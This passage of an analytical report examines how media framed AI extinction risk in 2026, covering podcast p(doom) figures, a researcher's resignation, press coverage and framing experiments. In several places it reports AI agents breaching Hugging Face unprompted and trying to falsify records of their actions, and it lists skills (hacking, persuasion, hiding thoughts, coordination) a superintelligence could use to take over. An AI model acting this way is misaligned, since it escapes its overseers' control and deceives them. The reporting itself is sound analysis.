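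The interviews also stay online unchanged. Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the classroom exercise at MIT, spoke to 80,000 Hours before RAND's experiment or the laboratory trial with beginners was published. All four interviews came before the break-ins of 2026. Newspaper readers can usually tell an old article by its date, but a podcast app may offer an interview from 2023 next to one from this week.

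### Probabilities of doom

AI researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity or do something comparably bad. Podcast hosts often ask for it. Hinton told Bartlett that he usually says 10 to 20 per cent, and admitted that this was a gut feeling. The number makes a convenient video title, but giving it can end the discussion too soon, before listeners learn which of the guest's beliefs produced it.

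Suppose that doom requires three things: somebody builds AI that is far more capable than people, people lose control of it, and the loss proves fatal. The probability of all three is

P(doom) = P(built) × P(control lost, if built) × P(fatal, if control lost)

One guest might think such AI very likely but fairly controllable, and multiply 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5. Another might think it unlikely but very hard to control, and multiply 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5. Both will say "10 per cent", but the first has good reason to work on methods of control, while the second may think it better not to build the AI at all. A third might give the same figure mainly because of the risk of engineered pandemics, which the formula leaves out as a form of misuse.

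The answers also depend on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and gave different groups slightly different questions. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was about AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10 per cent when it was about people's inability to control AI causing the same outcome. Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Naming a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine, even for specialists, and podcast guests usually describe a cause in detail before the host asks for a number.

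Asking guests for a probability has some value, because "a real possibility" could mean 1 per cent or 60. A guest who gives a figure has at least committed to a position, and listeners can then see that Hinton and a colleague who says "almost zero" really do disagree. A better interviewer would also ask what would cause the outcome, what period the figure covers, and what evidence would make the guest halve it.

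### "Something Big Is Happening"

A commentator can also reach a mass audience with a single essay. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, published "Something Big Is Happening" on X, and it got tens of millions of views within days. The essay was mostly about jobs. Shumer wrote that the newest models could do the technical part of his work, and that people in other professions should expect the same. The essay mentioned biological weapons and government surveillance only briefly, near the end.

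Shumer began by asking readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus abroad and most others thought they were exaggerating. Within weeks, offices and schools had closed. He thought AI had reached that same early stage, but that the change would be much bigger.

The comparison with Covid is persuasive because nearly every reader remembers having been wrong. It also makes scepticism about new warnings look like the mistake people made in 2020, just before the disaster. But readers remember Covid because it happened, and people also doubt warnings that come to nothing. If one alarm in twenty proves justified and people call all twenty exaggerated, their doubt doesn't help anyone tell which one to believe.

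Comparing AI to Covid leaves out the people responsible, because companies decide when to train and release an AI model, whereas a virus spreads without anybody's permission. Shumer's advice was likewise aimed at individuals. He told readers to pay for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day and put their finances in order. That might well help an accountant keep her job, but it would do nothing about an AI-assisted attack on her bank. Governments did not fight Covid mainly by telling people to get used to the virus.

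Marcus replied that Shumer had shown little evidence that the models were reliable. Shumer had cited measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and Marcus pointed out that these measurements count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. Reporters often leave out test conditions like this one, but here Shumer left it out himself. Millions of people had seen the essay before an editor considered it and Fortune republished it as commentary. Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic moved from social media into the news in a similar way in September.

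### What audience figures can't show

Researchers have for years studied how newspapers cover AI, but there seems to be no comparable count of the frames in long interviews about AI, and no published experiment on how those interviews affect listeners' opinions. The four episodes were chosen because they differ, so they can't show what is typical.

Pew's 32 per cent covers news of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many people have heard an hour-long discussion of biological weapons. It may also miss people who see a one-minute clip of Hinton on TikTok and don't think of it as getting news from a podcast. Such a clip is likely to include his "10 to 20 per cent" but leave out his admission that it was a gut feeling. View counts don't measure exposure well either, because they don't show how much of a video anyone watched.

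Even a perfect count of listeners would not show whether a podcast made them fear AI. If 60 per cent of an alarming show's audience feared AI, compared with 45 per cent of other people, the show might have caused the difference, or people who already feared AI might have been more likely to listen. To find out, researchers could pay a random half of a large group to listen to an AI interview and the other half to listen to something else, then question everyone that day and again some weeks later. They would also need to compare people who like such shows with people who would normally switch them off.

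Trust probably affects how much podcasts persuade their listeners. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that, among Americans who get news from podcasts, 31 per cent of Republicans and 15 per cent of Democrats trust it more than news from other sources. The same interview might therefore persuade Republicans more than Democrats. The share of adults who get news from podcasts was the same in August 2026 as a year earlier, so if podcasts changed opinion about AI during that year, they probably did so through what people said on them rather than by reaching many more listeners.

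## How did hacking incidents turn into news about human extinction?

In July 2026, most reporters covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as a hacking story involving a rogue machine. By mid-September, American television presenters were citing the same breach as a reason to fear that AI would kill everyone. The coverage changed over about a week, starting with a resignation.

### From a post to the evening news

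On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the posts, in which he also said that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in the press admit their fear in private. The Wall Street Journal, which had spoken to him, reported the resignation the same day, according to ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026).

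Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. He thought the risk from present models was low, but was worried about a future system that emerges once AI starts improving itself.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, while Mint's *Time Magazine's ‘AI Tipping Point’ cover sparks debate online* reported 153 million views in 36 hours. One person can account for several views, so the number of people was probably smaller than either figure. On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. He had already announced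 the bill on 3 September, before Coxon was known outside the industry.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on Saturday 12 September for the industry to slow development of its most powerful models so that safety measures could catch up. On Monday morning NBC's *Today* opened with "Doomsday warning!" The presenter, Savannah Guthrie, said that America's leading AI developers wanted a slowdown because "humanity itself is at risk". Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, called AI the "consensus top story" of that evening's newscasts.

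TIME published its cover story, Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, on 15 September. The cover shows a chatbot window with the typed question "How dangerous are you?", which the companies that build the chatbot could answer better than it can. When TIME announced the issue, it said that AI had shown that summer "how frighteningly capable it has become", linking the summer's hacks to the September alarm.

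*BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a Fox News opinion column reposted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, says that David Muir opened ABC's newscast that evening with President Trump rejecting the warnings. Muir reported that Trump had called it a "hoax" and thought the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ. "Hoax" is a strong form of the company hype frame because it implies that somebody is deceiving the public. But writers who use that frame usually want independent tests of the companies' claims, while Trump wanted no new safeguards.

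The central claim changed as it moved between speakers:

| Speaker | Who believes it | Claim | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 8 September | "The people building AI" | AI could kill everyone | End of the decade |
| Hubinger, in reply | Hubinger | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Muir, 15 September | "A former AI researcher" | More than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans | Within ten years |

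Muir attributed Hubinger's estimate to the man who had resigned. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, which made his estimate more surprising, and he had said that today's models posed little risk. Muir's sentence told viewers neither fact. The two deadlines also differ by about six years, since "the end of the decade" means around 2030 and Hubinger's ten years run to 2036.

### How the hack became evidence

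Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon mentioned hacking twice in his posts. He predicted systems that "can hack anything". In the most hopeful part of the posts, he called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down.

On television, the attack became an argument that extinction was likely. When Guthrie asked Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic how worried people should be, he answered "Extremely worried" and described the attack. She then raised "apocalyptic outcomes". Coxon also pointed to the hack when CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction, according to *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). Ball, a British science writer, thinks the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?"

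Several more things would have to happen before AI hacking could lead to human extinction. Future systems would have to become much better at hacking, pursue something that people would want to stop, avoid being switched off, and have some means of killing on an enormous scale. The July attack is good evidence that AI agents can break into a company without being asked to. It is weaker evidence that they can hide, because they worked on falsifying records of their actions but investigators later read their messages. It is no evidence that they have a means of killing on that scale.

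Hubinger fears that AI systems will soon do the research that produces better AI systems, and that nobody will be able to control the results. He would fear this even if OpenAI's agents had never carried out the attack. But self-improving software is hard to show on television, and the attack gave presenters an actual break-in at a real company to describe.

TIME later published an essay that made the connection explicit. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would kill all humans at roughly 50 per cent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest on the site Newsroom America, he wrote that such a system would need only four kinds of skill:

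- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act for it
- hiding its thoughts from people
- planning and coordination among many agents

In July, OpenAI's agents had shown some ability at all four of these skills except persuasion. Irving argued that companies already train for very similar skills. He said he wasn't claiming precision for his estimate, but the digest put "50% Chance" in its headline.

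None of the four skills kills anyone by itself, so extinction stories often add biological weapons or drones. Hinton discussed engineered viruses and autonomous weapons alongside loss of control in his 2025 interview on *The Diary of a CEO*. Separate news stories present germs and drones mainly as tools that terrorists or armies might use. In an extinction story, the AI takes the terrorist's place, and readers can mistake evidence about human misuse for evidence about what an AI would be able to do without a human directing it. The laboratory trial with beginners, for instance, tested what people could do with a chatbot's help. It didn't test what an AI could do by itself, which would depend on the people it could persuade or the equipment it could control.

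### Why so many stories looked alike

Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" appeared in headlines in the Khaleej Times, Fortune and The Indian Express (*‘Gambling with our lives’*), and in Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), which was online the morning after the post. TechSpot instead used "human extinction" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

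Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, described the habit before September in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. He said there has been a "swarming effect" among journalists since the rise of Twitter, because a subject that fills their own feeds seems to be what the whole world is discussing. But the matching headlines don't prove that reporters copied each other, because they were all reading the same public posts, and Fortune and the Khaleej Times also drew on news agencies, which supply many outlets with the same text.

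Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, blames the pace of announcements. She thinks newsrooms are rewarded for what is new and can suffer for being a day late, so reporters move on before finding out whether a product worked. A resignation post suits this system because it has a date, a named person and ready-made quotations, and a reporter can write it up without interviewing anyone. The Associated Press messaged Coxon, who didn't answer, and neither company replied immediately.

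Felix Simon, who studies journalism at Oxford, said that reporters tend to accept AI developers' claims without serious scrutiny. September complicates that criticism, because Coxon was attacking the developers. But Coxon's most striking claim was still about what insiders privately believe, which outsiders can't check. Many commentators took the insiders' jobs as proof. Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that people would have to be "morons" not to listen when the experts themselves say this. Ball objected that working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject, and said nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

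Reporters could also have asked Hubinger why he stayed at Anthropic. By 22 September, the Irish Times columnist Linehan (2026) was complaining in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". According to Simon, AI coverage tends to begin with utopias and dystopias and become more nuanced only after some months. If he is right, later coverage may provide some of those answers, but fewer people will be reading it.

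Most of the quotations from the television coverage come from conservative critics of the networks. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, part of the Media Research Center, whose stated mission is to combat "the falsehoods and censorship of the news media" and defend Judeo-Christian values. He wrote that ABC and NBC echoed "hysterical fears" while CBS was more balanced. The Fox News column accused the networks of reporting "forecasts, not facts". Anyone can check the quotations against a recording, but both writers picked the passages that suited their case. A few alarming introductions can't show how much of the month's news was about extinction. Measuring that would require counting minutes or articles, including the calm reports.

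### Fear as a sales pitch

The Associated Press reported that sceptics see the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Bode (2026) wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that doomsday talk helps technology companies overstate what their software can do. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but suspects that alarm can still work as salesmanship, a version of the argument that is harder to refute because it doesn't depend on anyone lying.

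Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but he would have said so even if it were one. A better reply to the charge of marketing is that such warnings are older than the products. In 1965, before anyone was selling chatbots, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, and wondered whether people could keep them under control. So the companies didn't invent the fear, though they may still find it useful.

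The companies' caution has also held back their own work. Both paused some evaluations after the summer's break-ins. At the end of September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. A delay can bring a company good publicity, but the company earns nothing from the model until it is released.

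The marketing theory also explains company announcements much better than it explains what Coxon said. Anthropic presents itself as the responsible AI company, and he told a very large audience that it wasn't acting responsibly, just as it was preparing to approach investors.

### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Bonilla accused the media of campaigning for "regulatory capture", in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its established firms. Townhall (2026) warned of a "government-built monopoly". Bode, who agrees with these conservatives on little else, also predicted "protectionist new AI laws" in 2027.

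Safety rules can help large companies by driving out smaller competitors. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on outside audits, a company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, while a start-up with $5 million would have to close. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its terms, and the main proposals in September would have restricted those companies most. The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and halt work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had set standards. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' abilities might be necessary. Amodei proposed opening the companies to outside evaluators. A pause could still protect the leaders, because a competitor one year behind would have to stay one year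 behind. The capture argument is a good reason to read each bill closely and exempt small developers where possible, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

Townhall's alternative is to trust competition, since "profit, reputation and self-preservation" give companies every reason to avoid a catastrophe. But OpenAI had these incentives in July and still restarted its hacking test after two alerts.

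### What the extinction stories may crowd out

Ball mainly complains that talk of the apocalypse draws attention away from fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violation and fake videos that undermine elections. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who calls such talk a convenient smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends it as one. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The Pulitzer Center was announcing grants of up to $25,000 each for nine journalists to investigate AI's current effects, so it was also explaining why its own programme matters.

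The distraction argument assumes that people who worry more about extinction will worry less about fraud, but they might instead come to distrust AI companies on every subject. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments. The hacking incidents are also a poor example of a distraction, because they had already harmed real organisations. Some remedies address both present harms and extinction risk. For example, an outside evaluator who can enter a company to look for signs of a dangerous superintelligence can also check whether someone has left the monitoring switched off.

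Ball's argument about responsibility is stronger. He says that people who warn of doom tend to describe AI agents as a natural phenomenon, like a virus, which lets the companies disappear from the story. He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noticed that the independent report on the Hugging Face attack gave the agents job titles such as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but didn't describe the companies as investigators with norms and ethics of their own. (Ball says that OpenAI commissioned this report, but the investigators took no payment.)

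He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI's poor security, and argues that the AI was never out of control because staff could have switched it off at any time, "had they been paying attention". That condition weakens the argument considerably, because few people would say that staff who weren't paying attention were in control, even if they could have switched the AI off.

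### Did the press exaggerate?

According to Bode, the press had told the public that software had "gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everybody. The French critic Thibault Prévost listed the ingredients of a media panic: a "civilisation" of machines, a prophet whom reporters called a whistleblower, and probabilities of extinction.

Some of the coverage deserves this criticism. "Doomsday warning!" is a poor way to introduce a disputed forecast. Calling Coxon a "whistleblower" is also generous, because the word suggests that he exposed hidden facts. His main disclosure was that some executives, whom he didn't name, are more frightened than they sound. Fortune wrote in its headline that he had quit over what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", meaning Anthropic, but he had spent those years at two companies and moved to Anthropic only in 2026.

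But Bode exaggerates too. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger mentioned awareness or sentience in the posts that started the episode, and an AI wouldn't need to be conscious to do damage. Bode says there was "zero evidence" for the danger, but in the same article he attributes Coxon's post to a recent series of hacks by AI agents. He also dismisses Coxon for working at Anthropic for only four months, without mentioning Coxon's years at OpenAI.

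Ball says that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". People do give probabilities for events that have never happened, such as the failure of a new type of reactor, but they are expected to explain how they reached the number, and Hubinger didn't in his post. His figure isn't unusual among AI researchers, though. Their median answer in the 2024 survey reached 10 per cent on one wording of the question, which didn't have Hubinger's ten-year limit.

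La Nación's *La impactante tapa de la revista Time* (2026) handled the same material better than most. The Argentine newspaper described TIME's cover and recounted events from Coxon's resignation through the hacks to Amodei's appeal. It then added that Anthropic's models had been undergoing tests with some protections deliberately switched off, and said this was important for judging what had happened.

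### Who paid the reporters?

Townhall accused TIME of hiding a conflict of interest. It wrote that two of the cover story's three reporters, Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, were affiliated with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and that TIME had "reportedly" not told its readers. The Tarbell Center pays for journalists to cover AI. Townhall's evidence was a post on X that said the center funds both men and is "controlled" by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives heavily to AI safety groups.

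Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes a one-year programme, with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom, and lists TIME among its past hosts. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reported for Semafor that TIME had taken four fellows over several years. Tarbell's backers include Coefficient Giving, the foundation set up to manage the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind *Slaughterbots*. Tarbell has several funders, and the word "controlled" is stronger than Tani's reporting supports.

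The claim about the two reporters is less certain. In a staff memo of 31 August, TIME (2026) said that Booth had joined in 2024 and was becoming a staff writer, and described Perrigo as one of its correspondents. This suggests that both men were ordinary employees by September, but the memo doesn't mention Tarbell, so it doesn't rule out that either had been a Tarbell fellow earlier or still received its support. The memo also came out two weeks before the accusation, so it isn't TIME's answer to it.

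Tarbell's best-known defence dates from December 2025, when its director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that the center keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said much the same. Semafor's Max Tani noted that fellows had written both favourable and critical stories about AI, and had criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

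Even with a firewall, a funder can influence coverage by choosing whom to train, so there is still reason to disclose the funding. NBC News faced the same question in the autumn of 2025, when a Tarbell fellow there reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profit critics. OpenAI complained that one of the groups in the story also funded Tarbell. The complaint was self-interested, but OpenAI was right that the story had omitted this. NBC added a note about the connection and did not change the story otherwise. TIME could add a one-sentence note too if either reporter has received money from Tarbell.

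Townhall applied the argument to Coxon too, reporting that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme connected with Moskovitz. Some people on X suspected that his posts were part of an organised campaign for regulation, but ASCII.jp reported that no independent evidence had confirmed that any political group or funder arranged them. A scholarship four years earlier might help explain why Coxon takes extinction seriously, but as Townhall conceded, the funding doesn't necessarily mean the concerns are unfounded.

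Disputes like this will probably become more common. Tarbell has pledged to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The first $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, a new NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and another $250,000 goes to a second NPR project. Independent experts who can judge these disputes may be hard to find. When Tani asked a leading expert on media ethics about the fellowships, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

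## Do these frames change what people think?

Researchers test whether a frame changes opinions by showing people different versions of a story and then asking everyone the same questions. They have done this with articles for and against AI, headlines about extinction, and descriptions of autonomous weapons.

### How a survey experiment works

Take the invented news item from the start, in which an AI model breaks into a practice network. Suppose a research team recruits 600 people and divides them at random into three groups of 200. The control group reads only the bare item. The second group reads the version about criminals, and the third reads the one about reckless managers. Everyone then says whether the government should license buyers. Their answer is the outcome, and these results are made up:

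| Version | Support a licence | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Bare item (control) | 90 of 200 (45%) | – |
| Criminals | 116 of 200 (58%) | +13 points |
| Reckless managers | 94 of 200 (47%) | +2 points |

The framing effect is the average answer in a treated group minus the average in the control group. For the criminals version, it is 58 − 45 = 13 percentage points. The team can attribute this difference to the story because random assignment spreads nervous people, programmers and everybody else about evenly across the groups. The balance isn't perfect, and with groups this small the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 23 points. The 2-point difference for the managers version could easily be due to chance.

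The control group in this experiment read the same news without the frame, so the 13-point difference comes from the added sentences. Most experiments on AI use a control group that reads no news, so they measure the combined effect of an article's frame and its news, and can't separate framing from ordinary persuasion.

### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

Critics of extinction stories say they draw attention away from harms AI is already doing. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them to fit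 the results.

Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text. The first group's headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, the second's covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered benefits. The control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

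Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they were asked only how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi later decided this question might mix up how likely people thought an outcome was with how bad they thought it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment and used all three measures in the third. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings.

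| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
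| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they could expect three or four to be significant by chance, and the adjusted P values allow for this.

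A change of 0.28 on a five-point scale is modest, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step while the rest don't change. Still, reading five headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

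In the second experiment, the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42, as the critics would predict, though the result narrowly missed significance. The fall didn't appear in the larger third experiment, where the published figures are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But the experiments weren't identical. Half the participants in the second were British, and each rated one statement about present harms, while participants in the third rated them all. The paper's text describes the evidence on impact as "mixed", which is more accurate than its title.

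The experiments are good evidence against the claim that people who read about extinction stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded, fairly cautiously, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

Other versions of the distraction argument are about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into a chain of claims, including that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that this hype draws attention from present harms. Any of these claims could be false. For example, the launch of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Technology executives who fight regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract lawmakers,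 but a survey of the public can't show whether they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

Newspapers could also distract readers through their choice of stories. An editor with room for one AI story may run one about extinction instead of one about fraud. Readers then miss what the fraud story would have taught them, even if the extinction story doesn't reduce their concern about fraud. Measuring that loss would require comparing readers of the catastrophe headlines with readers of the headlines about present harms, rather than with people who read nothing.

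Rating scales also let a participant give every danger a nine, whereas legislators and newspaper readers have limited time and have to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two experiments, but their main test of distraction uses ratings.

### Longer articles, larger effects

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used texts closer to real newspaper articles. Its participants were 3,165 Americans surveyed in May 2024. One group read a 426-word mock article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which promised better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personal teaching. Another read a 405-word article about what could go wrong in the same areas. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI, which the other groups also saw. All answers were on seven-point scales.

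| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | No significant change | −0.22 |
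| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The second and third rows have identical figures in the paper's text, which may be a copying error. Either way, the risks article had at least twice the effect of the benefits article. This doesn't show that bad news is generally more powerful than good news, because the experiment used only one article of each kind and the risks article may have been more convincing. The risks article also lowered people's trust in science generally, so a newspaper that runs many alarming AI stories could affect opinions about much more than AI.

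These effects are larger than those in an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, in which participants saw a single sentence and in some cases a picture. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent among people who saw no frame, 59 per cent among those who saw a sentence about making people safer and improving lives, and 55 per cent among those who saw one warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Some of the larger effect of articles must come from their reasons and examples, which a single sentence has little room for.

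The *Science Communication* experiment may also have overstated its effects. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article's page. This is reasonable for studying people who read the article, but the control group had no article, so its impatient members stayed in. The treated groups therefore had a larger share of patient people, and part of the difference between the groups may have existed before anyone read an article.

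Whether good news about AI makes people want less regulation seems to depend on the subject. The benefits article didn't have that effect. But *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an experiment with 2,142 participants, found that Americans who read positive messages about AI and the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies.

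### Which messages make people act?

Someone may accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff).

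Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest scores, and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. Most demographic groups ranked it last or second to last, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

MaxDiff is good at sorting messages because participants can't call them all excellent. They have to mark one in each set as least compelling, even if all 18 would have persuaded them to sign a petition. There was also no control group that saw no messages. The test therefore shows that warnings about extinction are less compelling than warnings about jobs, but not that they have no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they call the extinction warnings "ineffective".

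Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down the average. This happened to mental health with "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme would have averaged about zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as best and as worst about equally often. A different writer might have produced better messages about extinction, though probably not good enough to outscore the ones about jobs.

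The paper also offers psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't examine them, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation of AI, including regulation against catastrophic risks. They advise campaigners to start with jobs and children and then press for rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that would also guard against catastrophe. This aim explains why they measured willingness to act rather than understanding of the risks, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong. Reporters should know about this advice when a campaign group offers them a story about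 children and chatbots. The harm may be real and the group may care about it, but the group may also hope that the resulting law will guard against catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with these, because extinction headlines can make a catastrophe seem more possible without making people prefer a petition about it to one about jobs.

### Killer robots, by that name or another

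Experimenters have studied war more than the other three hazards. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked Americans about autonomous weapons. Some participants got no context, while others read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that public opposition to them is "contextual".

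The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who had earlier found that most Americans opposed such weapons, objected to Horowitz's study in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016). By her account, when participants were given no context, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. She complained that all the added contexts favoured the weapons. None mentioned dead civilians or malfunctioning robots, although people in her own survey had given such reasons for their opposition. She also cited research by Sarah Kreps, which found that polls inflated public support for drone strikes by describing them as legal and effective in the question.

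Horowitz replied in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had wanted to see how firm the opposition was. Carpenter had already shown that people disliked the weapons, so Horowitz tested whether good reasons would change their minds. He suspected that describing the weapons as performing worse would increase opposition, but he hadn't tested this. He also acknowledged that he had used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) rather than a representative one.

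The disagreement was partly legal. Campaigners for a ban had appealed to a clause in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience", and Horowitz thought it too early to say that these weapons violated the public's conscience. Carpenter thought Horowitz's questions measured when people would set their conscience aside. His participants also had to accept as fact something that nobody knew, which matters more for a study of news. A newspaper that states the same claim without saying who made it could change minds in the same way, and the claim might be false.

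Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" has surprisingly little effect on what people think of them. In a 2018 experiment, which they summarised for the politics site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons, using "killer robots" with some and "autonomous weapons" with others. The name made no significant difference. They also asked half the participants beforehand which science-fiction films and series they had seen, to put fictional robots in their minds, and asked the other half afterwards. The order made no significant difference across the whole sample either.

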